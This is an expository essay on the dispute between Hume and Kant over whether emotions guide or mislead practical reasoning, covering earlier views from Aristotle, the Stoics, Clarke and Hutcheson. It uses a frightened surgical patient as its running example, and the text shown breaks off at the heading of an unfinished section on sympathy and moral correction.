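# Emotion and Practical Reason: Hume, Kant and the Dispute over Whether Feelings Guide or Mislead Decisions

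## The question and the terms it needs

Practical reason is reasoning about what to do, rather than about what is true. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over what emotions such as fear, anger, joy and compassion contribute to it. Some hold that emotions show people what is worth pursuing, while others hold that emotions get in the way of working that out. Two eighteenth-century philosophers, the Scot David Hume and the Prussian Immanuel Kant, shaped the modern dispute. They disagreed about whether reason alone can move anyone to act.

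A surgeon tells a patient that an operation would very probably cure her, but that about one patient in a hundred dies from it. She is frightened, and she has to decide whether to have the operation.

Her fear might supply a motive. Knowing that the risk of death is one in a hundred sends her for a second opinion only because she minds dying. The fear might also set an end, so that she came in wanting to be rid of her pain and now wants above all to avoid the operation. It might reveal a danger she could not have put into words, if the surgeon's hurried manner frightens her and the surgeon really is careless. It might speed the choice by driving everything else out of her mind, so that she decides by evening instead of in a month. Or it might distort her sense of the odds, so that one in a hundred feels like one in three.

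Emotion can play several of these roles at once, so "emotion helps us decide" and "emotion clouds our judgement" are unsatisfying claims to argue about. An argument about one role may not tell us anything about the others. For example, a proof that nobody acts without some desire would not show that fear is good at detecting danger. An experiment in which frightened people overestimate risks would not show that they could choose well without fear.

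### Three questions

People who argue about the patient's fear may also be answering different questions without noticing. The psychological question is what will lead her to have the operation or refuse it. The normative question is what reason she has to go through with it, whether or not that reason moves her. The question about knowledge is how she can find out whether the life she would have afterwards is worth the risk.

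The answers can easily differ. She may have excellent reason to have the operation but be too frightened to agree to it. A dread of hospitals left over from childhood may move her to refuse without giving her any reason to. Or her fear may inform her that the surgeon is careless without moving her to refuse.

### What an emotion is

No definition of emotion is generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) sorts theories by whether they treat emotions mainly as feelings, evaluations or motivations, and presents counterexamples to each kind.

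The American psychologist William James proposed in 1884 that an emotion is a bodily feeling. The body reacts to a perceived danger, and the awareness of that reaction is the fear, so people are afraid because they tremble, not the other way round. The patient's fear would then be her sense of a pounding heart and a tight stomach. This account does not easily explain why people defend their emotions with reasons. The patient can justify her fear by citing the death rate, but nobody can justify the taste of chocolate or a pain in the lower back.

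If her fear is instead a judgement that something threatens her, as philosophers such as Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum have held, it is easy to see why she can give reasons for it. But this account has trouble explaining recalcitrant emotions, which persist even though the person judges them to be mistaken. Many people, for example, fear flying even though they judge it to be safe. Defenders reply that a person can hold two contradictory judgements at once, and that "judgement" should cover taking the world to be a certain way without putting it into words, as infants and animals do. The encyclopedia objects that broadening the word far enough makes the theory trivially true, and this seems right.

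Other philosophers, including Christine Tappolet, compare emotions to perceptions. On this account, fear can persist despite a judgement that contradicts it. The operation can look dangerous to a patient who believes it is safe, much as a straight pencil in a glass of water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

Other theories define an emotion as a readiness to act, or as the cause of that readiness. This makes motivation part of the definition, but it is hard to say what grief or regret makes anyone ready to do.

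Most of these theories hold that emotions are about something. In 1963 the philosopher Anthony Kenny distinguished an emotion's particular object, here the operation, from its formal object, the property that a person ascribes to the particular object by having the emotion. The formal object of fear is danger. An emotion is fitting if its particular object has the property ascribed to it. A swimmer's fear of a shark alongside is fitting, but fear of a lifelike remote-controlled replica is unfitting, even though the swimmer has good evidence of danger. Whether an emotion is fitting is separate from whether it helps. Panic in a burning house is fitting, but it may make someone run through the nearest door into the one room without an exit.

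Hume disagreed. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he claimed that when he is angry, his anger no more refers to another object than does his being thirsty, sick or over five feet tall. Few philosophers of emotion now accept this claim, which matters because he relied on it in arguing that passions cannot conflict with reason.

### From Aristotle to Hutcheson

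Aristotle, in the fourth century BC, thought that upbringing and practice could train people's emotions to suit the situation. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he described virtue as partly a matter of feeling fear, anger or pity at the right times, about the right things, towards the right people and to the right degree. An Aristotelian would expect a brave patient to be somewhat afraid, because there is something to fear.

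The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, wanted to eliminate the fear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Stoicism, they analysed each ordinary emotion as the judgement that something present or expected is good or bad, and the judgement that a certain reaction to it is appropriate. Fear concerns a future evil, distress a present evil, appetite a future good and delight a present good. In the standard case both judgements are false, because the Stoics counted only virtue as good and only vice as bad. In their view, illness and death make no difference to a person's happiness, so the frightened patient has made a mistake about value, and correcting it would remove the fear.

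A Stoic sage in her position would probably still have the operation, and calmly, because the Stoics classed health as a "preferred indifferent", something that a sensible person normally selects over its opposite. Ancient critics objected that if health contributes to happiness, it is a good after all, and if it contributes nothing, the sage who selects it is pursuing something other than happiness, even though the Stoics took happiness to be the goal of everything people do. Scholars still disagree about whether the Stoics can answer this objection. The Stoics also allowed the sage more feeling than the caricature suggests. A sage could have "good feelings" towards real goods such as virtuous friends, as well as involuntary first reactions that come before any judgement, and so might flinch at the surgeon's news.

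By the early eighteenth century, the argument had moved to where morality comes from. The English philosopher and clergyman Samuel Clarke grounded morality in reason in lectures published in 1706, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke*. In the text reproduced by CCEL, an online library of Christian writings, Clarke argued that some actions fit the relations between people and things and others do not, and that anyone with ordinary understanding can see this as plainly as that one number is larger than another. He held that it is fitter to save an innocent person whose life is in our power than to let that person die, even if we never promised to help. Clarke answered the objection that nations and learned people disagree about right and wrong by comparing it to painting, where two colours can blend so gradually that nobody can see the border between them, although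 red and blue are still different colours.

Clarke meant fitness to answer all three questions together. People know it by reason, it obliges them, and it directs their wills unless carelessness or some "unreasonable and prevailing passion" interferes. He conceded that morality differs from arithmetic in one way, since people can refuse to do what is plainly right but cannot withhold assent from a plain truth. This is awkward for him, because if one person can see what is right and remain unmoved, perhaps something besides seeing it explains why another person is moved. Clarke thought instead that the failure to act is what needs explaining, and that passion is usually the cause. Hume names no opponent when he begins his attack on this view, but the doctrine he describes, that every rational creature must regulate its actions by reason, is very close to one of Clarke's headings.

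Before Hume, Francis Hutcheson, an Irish-born philosopher who taught at Glasgow, distinguished two kinds of reasons in his *Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728, reprinted by the Online Library of Liberty). Exciting reasons are truths that move someone to act, and justifying reasons are truths that lead people to approve of an act. He argued that exciting reasons always presuppose some desire or instinct. For example, someone might say that we pursue the public good because God wills it, and that we do as God wills because God is our benefactor. Hutcheson thought that only an instinct, and no further reason, could explain why we go along with benefactors. He also argued that the truth that a hundred people's happiness is a greater sum than one person's will not move anyone who does not already care about others, just as the truth that a hundred stones are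 more than one will not move a man who has no desire for heaps.

Hutcheson holds that justifying reasons presuppose a moral sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*, he defines a sense as any disposition of the mind to receive ideas, and to feel pleasure and pain, independently of the will. The moral sense is the one by which people perceive virtue and vice. People can morally approve of something that isn't to their advantage, and even a condemned criminal may approve of a just sentence. Reasoning can still affect this approval. A compassionate onlooker may find a punishment cruel until she considers the good that comes of it, and then the same moral sense may lead her to approve.

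His contemporary John Balguy objected that this makes virtue arbitrary, because God might have given people the opposite instincts. Hutcheson could answer that a benevolent God would never have done so, but this will persuade only those who already believe in such a God. Interpreters also disagree about what the moral sense does. In some passages an action seems to be good because it pleases this sense, and in others the sense detects goodness that was already there. If human feelings changed, what is good would change too on the first reading, while on the second people would just no longer recognize it.

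### Hume, Kant and the word "passion"

Hutcheson influenced Hume, and Kant cited him, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* records. The two went in different directions.

Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act: it discovers facts and works out means. The ends come from the passions.

Kant held that reason can set ends and move people by itself, through a moral law that binds them regardless of what they want. He gave some feelings a part in this, above all respect, which awareness of the moral law produces.

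Hume and Kant meant different things by "passion". For Hume, a passion is any desire, aversion or emotion. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he lists desire and aversion, grief and joy, hope and fear. He also recognised calm passions, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, which are real desires but cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason.

Kant drew finer distinctions, and according to *Kant's Taxonomy of the Emotions* he had no single German word for what English speakers now call emotion. *A Life Without Affects and Passions* (Formosa, 2011) sets out Kant's terms. An affect is a sudden, brief surge of feeling that prevents reflection, as when a commander in his dressing gown hears that the enemy is upon him. A feeling is an affect when the person can no longer weigh it against their other feelings, not merely when it is intense. An inclination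 is a habitual desire that comes from our nature rather than from reason. A passion is an inclination so strong that reason can govern it only with difficulty or not at all. Kant's example is an ambitious man who also wants friends and money, but whose ambition blinds him to the risk of ending up hated and poor.

| State | Hume's word | Kant's word |
|---|---|---|
| A steady love of life | calm passion | inclination |
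| Fear that leaves the patient able to think | passion | feeling |
| Terror that stops her thinking | violent passion | affect |
| Ambition that blinds a man to his other aims | passion | passion |

A passion in Kant's sense can coexist with cool planning, and he thought this made it worse than an affect. *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* treats a tendency to affects as a childish weakness compatible with the best will, since an affect soon passes. A passion leaves a person time to brood and to adopt evil as a principle. (Project Gutenberg's edition uses "emotion" where Kant means affect, so a reader who doesn't know this will think him much more hostile to emotion than he was.) He asked people to be rid of affects and passions, but he thought it would be harmful as well as futile to root out the natural inclinations. Formosa concludes, plausibly, that Kant sounds like a Stoic on this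 subject but is closer to Aristotle.

Hume's and Kant's best-known remarks on the passions do not contradict each other, because the two men meant different things by the word. Hume counted kindness to children as a passion when he called reason the slave of the passions, while Kant had something like addiction in mind when he wrote that "no human being wishes to have passions".

Hume and Kant still disagree once their terms are translated. Suppose the patient lies awake in terror but has the operation the next morning anyway. Hume would call this strength of mind, meaning that a calm passion, her love of life, had outweighed a violent one. Kant could agree that this often happens, but he would add that she might instead have gone in because she judged that she had a duty to preserve her life, in which case reason would have moved her. The two cases look alike to an observer and may feel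 alike to the patient. Hume thought philosophers had come to believe in the second kind because a calm desire is easily mistaken for reasoning.

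## Hume's argument that reason alone cannot move us

Hume thought that a judgement of duty could not get the patient to the operating theatre without a passion. In ten paragraphs of the *Treatise*, he argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act and cannot oppose a passion over what to do. His three arguments concern what reasoning can find out, what it takes to stop an impulse, and whether passions represent anything.

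### What reasoning can find out

Hume recognises two kinds of reasoning. Demonstrative reasoning finds relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. Probable reasoning uses experience to find out what causes what.

Arithmetic affects what people do, and Hume explains how with the example of a merchant who adds up his accounts with someone. The merchant wants to know what single sum would have the same effect as all the separate items together when he pays his debt or buys at the market. If he had no wish to pay or to buy, the total would be useless to him. Demonstrative reasoning therefore influences action only by helping people to judge causes and effects.

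In Hume's view, judgements about causes and effects do not supply an impulse either. Someone who expects pain from a thing feels an aversion to it, and the aversion spreads to whatever she believes will cause the pain. The patient dreads her pain, so when the surgeon tells her that an operation would end it, she wants the operation. If he told her that tablets would work as well, she would want the tablets. The impulse comes from her dread, and her reasoning directs it. If she cared about neither the operation nor its effects, it would not matter to her that one causes the other.

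Rachel Cohon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, calls Hume's argument largely empirical. Hume looks at each kind of reasoning and finds that it affects action only when someone already cares about something.

Hume's list of the kinds of reasoning may be incomplete. Believers in practical reasoning think that some reasoning ends in a decision or an intention instead of a truth. Hume leaves this kind off his list without arguing against it. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, calls the list "a terrible premise", because nobody who needed persuading of the conclusion would grant it. Hume could challenge his opponents to name a decision that someone reached without caring about anything beforehand, which is a good challenge but not a proof.

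The prospect of pain also raises a difficulty. Suppose the patient feels well but concludes from a scan that she will be in pain within a year, and begins to dread it. Her reasoning seems to have produced the dread. Cohon points out that in an earlier section of the *Treatise*, "Of the influence of belief", Hume seems to say plainly that beliefs about future pleasure and pain cause motivating passions. Hume also held that only experience can show what causes what, so he could not rule out in advance that a belief might cause a passion.

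Cohon and Elizabeth Radcliffe disagree about whether Hume thought beliefs alone can motivate us. According to Radcliffe's *Reason, Morality, and Hume’s “Active Principles”* (2008), Cohon reads Hume as denying that reason alone motivates but allowing that beliefs do. These claims are compatible if "reason" means the activity of comparing ideas. The patient's reasoning is over once she believes that pain is coming, and her dread is an effect of that belief rather than another step in the reasoning. On Radcliffe's own reading, beliefs influence conduct only when some passion or desire is also present. The patient was averse to pain all along, and this aversion affected her conduct once the scan led her to believe that pain was coming. *David Hume*, by Qu and Radcliffe, sets out both readings.

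If Cohon is right, Hume's conclusion is weaker than most people think, because reasoning can then lead someone to go to hospital by producing a belief about pain. Modern defenders of the theory that every action needs a desire as well as a belief generally want the stronger conclusion that most people attribute to Hume.

### What it takes to stop a passion

Suppose terror is driving the patient out of the waiting room. Hume argues that only an impulse in the other direction could keep her in her chair. If reason supplied that impulse, it would also have moved her to act if she had felt no terror. But he has already argued that reason cannot move anyone by itself. So if she stays, something other than reason must be keeping her there, and Hume concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

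This argument depends on the previous one, so anyone who rejects Hume's survey of reasoning can reject this argument too. Still, Simon Blackburn, reviewing Radcliffe's 2018 book *Hume, Passion, and Action* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, reports that she finds Hume most original here. Many earlier writers, including Descartes, Locke and even Clarke, had thought that reason needs help from something else to engage the passions, and Hume added that it needs the same help to control them.

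Hume allows that reasoning can end a passion by removing the belief behind it. If he wants a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, and someone convinces him that it won't, he stops wanting it. Hume does not count this as reason opposing passion, because the passion ends without any conflict between them. He claims that such passions end "the moment" people see their mistake, but recalcitrant emotions such as the fear of flying show that this is too optimistic. Hume seems to have known this, since Millgram notes that elsewhere in the *Treatise* Hume expects people who are already pursuing something to keep wanting it after they learn it will not serve their purpose.

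Hume can explain why a nervous flyer boards the plane without supposing that reason alone moved her. He can say that her wish to see her sister outweighed her fear, and that by judging the plane safe, she recognised that she could make the visit at little risk.

Hume's view also leaves room for self-control. On Radcliffe's account, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports it, people can set some passions against others by imagining future pleasure and pain. The patient might picture herself walking without pain next summer, and that hope might keep her in the waiting room.

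### Whether passions are about anything

Hume's remaining argument rests on his theory of the mind. He divides the mind's contents into impressions, which people feel, and ideas, which they think with. Ideas are fainter copies of impressions, as the memory of a burn is a copy of the pain. Hume argues that only a copy can be true or false, because falsehood is a disagreement between a copy and what it represents. A passion is an impression, an "original existence" that copies nothing, so it cannot contradict the truth.

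Cohon points out that this argument has nothing to do with impulses. People give up an opinion when they find it contradicts the facts. If passions cannot contradict anything, nobody can start or stop one by finding it true or false. Later in the *Treatise*, Hume applies the same reasoning to volitions and actions.

But suppose the patient comes to believe that her surgeon played down the risk, and she is angry with him. Unlike her height, her anger is about something, namely the surgeon and what he did. If he actually explained the risk fully and she misheard, her anger was a mistake.

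Blackburn reports that Radcliffe rejects the charge that Hume overlooked or denied that emotions are about things. Hume's text gives her reading some support. When he says that a passion represents nothing, he explains that it is not a copy, and the patient's anger is not a picture of her surgeon. He also says that judgements can accompany passions, so he could hold that her anger is about the surgeon because a thought of the surgeon comes with it. His account of pride is similar. In Qu and Radcliffe's example, a lovely painting of mine gives me pleasure, and my pride is a separate pleasure associated with the idea of myself.

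One problem with this defence is that an accompanying thought does not settle whom the anger is directed at. Thinking about the surgeon may also make the patient angry with her husband, who recommended him. Cottrell, in *Representation and Copying in Hume’s Treatise and Later Works*, also argues that readings which explain representation by copying do not fit Hume's own account of the passions. And if Hume meant only that passions are not copies, it does not follow that they can't be mistaken, since the sentence "the surgeon lied" can be false even though it does not resemble the surgeon.

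Millgram suggests that Hume held this view because he was trying to explain how one idea can play different roles in the mind. Someone can imagine a golden mountain, believe that there is one, or want one. Hume thought of ideas as something like pictures, which can only get brighter or dimmer if they are to keep showing the same thing. Belief is then a brighter picture than imagining. Desire doesn't fit on this scale, because more evidence for the mountain makes the belief brighter without turning it into a desire, and a fading desire does not become a belief. Hume therefore had to treat desires as something other than pictures. Millgram adds that Hume admitted in an appendix to the *Treatise* that he had been wrong to think ideas of the same object could differ only in brightness.

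Hume's conclusion about motivation can hold even if passions represent something. Suppose that fear represents danger, so that the patient's fear is mistaken if there is no danger. Knowing about the danger may still move her only because she does not want to die, and that desire does not seem to be a report that could turn out false. Millgram is less hopeful. He thinks the picture theory also made Hume's list of two kinds of reasoning seem complete, so people who reject the theory cannot borrow either argument. They do need another reason to accept the list, but they can still challenge Hume's opponents to find a decision that began from no desire or concern, because that challenge does not require any theory of ideas.

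Hume later stopped giving these arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) he briefly asserts that reason does not move us, but does not argue for it. Qu and Radcliffe report that his *Dissertation on the Passions* (1757), usually taken to be a reworking of the second book of the *Treatise*, omits more than 85 per cent of the original, including all three arguments. Scholars disagree about whether he had changed his mind. He may just have wanted a shorter book, since in 1751 he had written of an earlier rewriting that by shortening the questions he made them "more complete".

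### The scratched finger

Hume allows people to call a passion unreasonable in two cases. In one, the passion rests on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a patient grieves over a tumour that is really a smudge on the scan. In the other, the person chooses means that will not achieve the end, such as treating a real tumour with herbal tea. Hume says that in both cases, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion.

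"Mistaken" would have been a better word than "unreasonable", because the swimmer who flees the replica shark has a false but reasonable belief.

Hume thinks that when a passion involves neither kind of mistake, reason can neither justify nor condemn it. He gives three examples of preferences that are not contrary to reason. A man might prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He might choose his total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest discomfort. Or he might prefer what he admits is his lesser good to his greater good.

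The man in Hume's example who ruins himself for a stranger is completely unselfish, so Hume isn't defending selfishness with the scratched finger, although people often quote it that way. Nor does he call any of these preferences reasonable. Weltman, in *Reason is the Slave to the Passions*, says that for someone with a strong enough aversion to the scratch and a weak enough desire to save the world, it would be "rational to let the world be destroyed". That goes further than Hume, who denies that reason can either approve or condemn a passion. Hume could still think such a person monstrous, but he would say that this judgement comes from feeling, as he thinks all moral judgements do.

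The preference for a lesser good is the most important of the three, because it is so common. The patient might agree that ten more years of health would be better for her than avoiding one miserable week, and still have a stronger desire to avoid the week. Hume compares this to a one-pound weight that lifts a hundred pounds because of where it sits on the lever. A small good close at hand can produce a stronger desire than a great good years away. Most people would call the patient irrational, but Hume has to say that she is not, provided she has made no mistake about the facts. Kant's followers consider this a serious defect in Hume's view.

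### Calm passions

People often feel that reason has overcome a desire when, in Hume's view, another passion has. In Weltman's example, someone refuses a delicious piece of cake because it is unhealthy. Hume would say that a calm, settled passion for health has overcome a sudden, violent passion for cake.

People mistake calm passions for reason because reasoning, too, usually produces no noticeable emotion. Hume says calm passions are "more known by their effects" than by any immediate feeling. For example, a father may feel no particular tenderness for days, and his kindness to his children shows mainly when he packs their lunches or gets up with them at night.

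A calm passion can be strong, and the same passion can be calm at one time and violent at another. Hume counts resentment among the calm desires, and in the next paragraph describes the violent resentment he feels when someone injures him. Qu and Radcliffe quote his admission that the division between calm and violent passions is "far from being exact".

Hume thought other philosophers had noticed only half of what moves people. Some said that people always pursue the greatest good they can see, but people often knowingly act against their own interests. Others said that whatever makes people most uneasy at the moment decides what they do, but people often resist a violent passion for the sake of a long-term plan. Either a calm or a violent passion can win, depending on the person's character and present mood. Hume adds that even people with strength of mind sometimes give in to a violent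 passion.

This may explain too much. If Hume can credit people with an unfelt passion whenever they act against the desires they feel, nothing anyone does could count against his view. He needs evidence of the calm passion other than the action it is supposed to explain, and sometimes he has it. For forty years the patient has looked both ways before crossing the road, which is evidence of her love of life, and that love would turn into violent fear if a lorry came at her.

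But this evidence does not settle the dispute. A rationalist could predict the same careful behaviour by saying that the patient has recognised for forty years that she has reason to stay alive. Hume has shown that the experience of reason defeating desire does not prove that reason ever does so. Calm passions are also slightly awkward for Hume, because he distinguishes impressions from ideas by their greater force, and a passion that someone barely notices has little force.

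### Whether Hume believed in practical reason at all

Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be" the slave of the passions. The "ought" is puzzling, because if reason can't do anything else, there seems no point in saying it shouldn't. He may be replying to the moralists he describes at the start of the section, who say that a person ought to oppose any motive that competes with reason until he has subdued it. If reason cannot oppose a passion, these moralists are asking for something impossible, and people ought to ask reason only for what it can do. On this reading, the "ought" needs no argument beyond the one Hume has already given.

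It could also mean that people ought to use reason to get what they want. That would make Hume an instrumentalist, someone who thinks reason requires people to take the means to their ends but cannot determine what ends they should have. Many philosophers today use "Humean" in this sense.

Millgram thinks it is a misreading to call Hume an instrumentalist. He takes Hume to conclude "that there is no such thing as practical reasoning at all", not even about means. Suppose a man wants a persimmon and works out that there is one on top of the refrigerator. He has no competing desires, but he feels no inclination to fetch it. An instrumentalist would call him irrational. On Millgram's reading, Hume would say the man has made no mistake, because reasoning can establish where the persimmon is but cannot require him to fetch it.

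Jean Hampton reached a similar conclusion in an article published the same year. *Hume and Practical Reason* (Kong, 2013) quotes and criticises that article. Hampton held that on Hume's view "there are no rational standards of action". She argued that "take the means to your ends" is a rule that binds people whether or not they want to follow it, and that such a rule is just as hard to fit into a purely natural world as a moral law. She thought Hume had seen this but modern instrumentalists have not.

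Hampton also thought Hume slipped once, in his discussion of property, where he says that greed must necessarily change its direction "upon the least reflection" because restraint satisfies it better than freedom does. She suspected he meant that it *ought* to change direction, which would bring back the rule he had rejected. But Hume may have been predicting what greedy people will do once they think about it.

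Kong objects that Hampton reads Hume through Kant, and that Hume would never have called advice about means an imperative. She thinks Hume did have a conception of practical reason, closer to Aristotle's, in which people use reason to express and refine the values they share with others. A more recent article, *Humean Rationality* (2025), also argues that Hume's theory contains norms and is not purely instrumental. Kong may well be right that Hume would have found Hampton's vocabulary strange, but she agrees with Hampton that he has no rational standards of action, at least none independent of people's shared practices.

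This section of the *Treatise* favours Millgram and Hampton. When Hume says that a passion is unreasonable if someone chooses insufficient means, he is talking about people who are wrong about what will work. The man with the persimmon isn't wrong about anything, so neither of Hume's two cases covers him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, though, that Hume never says outright whether failing to take the known means to an end is contrary to reason. He may not have thought the question needed an answer, because he believed that wanting something normally makes people want the means to it. If he was right, they seldom need a rule requiring them to take those means.

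## How Hume derives moral judgement from feeling

If reason alone moves nobody to act, and moral opinions do move people, it seems to follow that moral opinions cannot come from reason alone. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section from the third book of the *Treatise*, uses this argument against Clarke and other rationalists:

1. Morality influences people's passions and actions.
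2. Reason alone does not influence them.
3. So moral distinctions do not come from reason alone.

Hume had already argued for the claim about reason, and he supports the claim about morality by appealing to common experience. People avoid some actions because they think them unjust, and perform others because they think they have a duty to. If morality had no such influence, he adds, nobody would take the trouble to teach it.

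Clarke would deny that reason alone has no influence, and so would Kant.

Other opponents, now called externalists, deny that morality influences people in the way the argument requires. They hold that someone can recognise a duty and have no motive to do it. A man may sincerely believe that he ought to visit his sick aunt and feel no inclination to go. Externalists can grant that moral opinions usually affect what people do, because most people want to do what is right. But then the opinion moves people only with the help of a desire, and Hume allows that ordinary factual beliefs can do the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he seems to need the claim that moral judgements move people without any further passion, and he offers no support for it. This is probably the weakest point in the argument.

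One can also accept both premises and reject the conclusion. Hume's claim that "an active principle can never be founded on an inactive" is doubtful. An apple tree produces apples that nourish people, though the tree itself does not. Reasoning might likewise produce a moral belief that moves people to act, even if the reasoning itself does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more modest reading, on which Hume shows only that comparing ideas is a different activity from telling virtue from vice.

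### Looking for the vice in a murder

Hume also has an argument that does not depend on what motivates people. He holds that reasoning concerns either relations between ideas or matters of fact, so if reason discovers vice, vice must be one of these.

Clarke held that morality consists in relations. Hume gives the counterexample of an oak that drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops and kills the oak. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderer does to the parent he kills, but nobody blames the sapling. The obvious objection is that saplings don't choose to kill. Hume answers that the choice only causes the killing and doesn't change the relations.

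Clarke could reply to this argument that the killer's knowledge and intentions are part of the relation. Hume gives a better argument in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. Oedipus did not know that the man he killed was his father, but Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother when he had her killed. Hume concludes that people who condemn Nero feel a horror to which he had hardened himself, rather than noticing a relation that he overlooked. Clarke could still insist that Nero overlooked the unfitness of the act. Hume could then only ask him what that relation consists in, as he asks his opponents.

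To show that vice is not a matter of fact about the action, Hume asks his readers to examine a wilful murder. They will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that they could call the vice. They will find the vice only when they look into themselves and notice a feeling of disapproval.

Hume ends the section by complaining that writers on morality suddenly switch from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be, without explaining how. Many twentieth-century philosophers took him to mean that no moral conclusion follows from facts alone. On another reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, he means that people could not have discovered virtue and vice without feeling, but once they have the ideas, they can infer from the facts that a particular person is vicious. Hume often makes such inferences himself, which favours the second reading.

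### Gilding and staining

In the appendix to the *Enquiry*, Hume contrasts reason with taste, his name for the capacity to feel beauty and ugliness, virtue and vice. Reason shows objects as they are, while taste adds to them, "gilding or staining all natural objects with the colours, borrowed from internal sentiment". Hume notes that Euclid explained every property of the circle but never mentioned its beauty, because the beauty is the figure's effect on minds like ours.

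For Hume, feeling is a source of value in that it creates virtue and vice rather than detecting them. In a world where nobody could feel approval, people might still help one another, but their kindness would not be a virtue.

Hume says something similar about the ends people pursue. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to stay healthy. If asked why he wants that, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he cannot give a reason. The chain of reasons has to stop at something people want for its own sake, and Hume thinks only feeling can make them want it.

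Hume's word "gilding" is slightly unfortunate because it suggests cheap metal under gold, as if people who admire kindness were mistaken. His comparison with colour is better. He notes that the philosophy of his day treated colours and heat as perceptions in the mind, yet people still used colour to pick ripe fruit. He expected his discovery about virtue to make just as little practical difference, because nothing concerns people more than their own pleasure and uneasiness.

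But creatures with different feelings would have different values. Hume imagines an absolutely malicious being that takes pleasure in whatever makes society miserable. He doubts that any human being is like this, but reason could not show such a being that its values were wrong. Balguy had already objected to Hutcheson's theory on much the same grounds. Hume accepts the consequence more openly than Hutcheson, saying that the standard of taste comes from "the internal frame and constitution of animals".

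Ordinary people's feelings also differ, and a professor is not virtuous just because her unfair marking pleased the student who got the A. Hume therefore says that approval is a particular kind of pleasure, as different from others as the pleasure of music is from that of wine. People feel it only when they consider a character in general, without reference to their own interest. An enemy's courage makes him dangerous, but someone with enough self-command can still esteem it, just as they can admit that he sings well. Hume must then explain why people take pleasure in qualities that do them no good.

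### Sympathy

Hume's explanation is sympathy, the process that passes any feeling, cheerful or miserable, from one person to another. *Of the love of fame* describes the steps. Suppose a patient's brother visits her on the morning of her operation. He sees that she is pale, hears her voice shake, and forms an idea of her fear. At first her fear is only something he knows about her, like her age. Then the idea becomes livelier until he is frightened too. Hume thinks this can happen because an idea differs from an impression only in being less lively, so an idea of fear becomes actual fear when it is lively enough.

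The process can also start from the causes of a feeling. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume says that if he were present at a terrible surgical operation, the sight of the instruments, the bandages and the irons being heated would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun.

The extra liveliness comes from the brother's awareness of himself. According to Hume, everyone always has an extremely lively impression of themselves, and some of its liveliness spreads to whatever they associate with themselves. All human beings resemble one another, so anyone can catch a stranger's fear to some degree. A shared language, country or temperament strengthens the association, and so do nearness, family ties and acquaintance. The brother therefore feels more for his sister than for the stranger in the next bed, and more for that stranger than for a patient in another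 country.

As evidence for his theory of sympathy, Hume describes people of good family who lose their money and leave to do menial work among strangers. At home, the people who despise them would be both relatives and neighbours. After the move, their relatives are far away and their neighbours are unrelated to them, so the contempt of each hurts less. But he also says the new neighbours do not know that they were once better off, which would make the move attractive even if his theory were false.

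A more serious difficulty is that in the first book of the *Treatise*, as Qu and Radcliffe explain, Hume looks for an impression of an enduring self and finds none. He limits that result to the self as it concerns thought and imagination, so he may have had some other self-awareness in mind here. In the *Enquiry* he drops the mechanism. Hume says there that it is needless to ask why people have fellow-feeling, since experience shows that they do. (Kant later distinguished feelings that people merely catch from a sympathy they can choose to cultivate.)

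Sympathy produces approval when someone thinks about a character trait and shares the pleasure it tends to cause. Hume concludes that people approve of traits that are useful or agreeable to the person who has them or to others.

### The servant and Brutus

Hume himself raises an objection to this account. People sympathise more with those near them, but their considered moral judgements mostly don't vary with distance. English people sympathise more with the English than with the Chinese, yet they approve equally of the same qualities in both countries, so it may seem that approval cannot come from sympathy.

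Hume answers by comparing a diligent, faithful servant with Marcus Brutus, the Roman senator who helped kill Julius Caesar and whom Hume calls a renowned patriot. If the servant sits up all night with his master's sick child, the master sees the child's relief and benefits from the help himself. But he knows Brutus only from books, and the Romans Brutus hoped to free died nearly eighteen hundred years before Hume wrote. Sympathy therefore gives the master much warmer feelings for the servant than for Brutus.

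The master then corrects for his position by taking what Hume calls a general point of view. He sets aside his own interest and considers how each man affects the people around him, whom Hume calls his "narrow circle". For the servant this is the household, and for Brutus it is his fellow Romans. The master realises that if he were as close to Brutus as he is to his servant, he would admire Brutus far more. So he does not call the servant the better man, even though he is fonder of him.

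People do the same when they judge size. In the *Enquiry*, Hume says an object at double the distance casts an image half as large on the eye, but people still judge it to be the same size because they know the image would grow if they walked towards it.

People also correct for luck. A generous man in a dungeon cannot help anybody, but people still call him virtuous because his generosity would normally do good. Hume thinks people make these corrections because they could not otherwise talk to one another about character. Without them, every master would praise his own servant above everyone else's, and would have to change his mind if the servant went to work next door.

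The general point of view is convenient because it helps people agree, but that doesn't explain why its verdicts are correct. A town could also agree by sharing a prejudice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Hume's moral philosophy reports that scholars disagree about this. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord emphasises that a common viewpoint avoids practical conflicts, while Cohon argues that it is the one most likely to produce true moral beliefs. A further problem is that Caesar belonged to Brutus's circle, and Hume gives no rule for weighing Caesar's view of Brutus against that of the Romans who wanted Caesar dead.

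### Whether reason does the correcting

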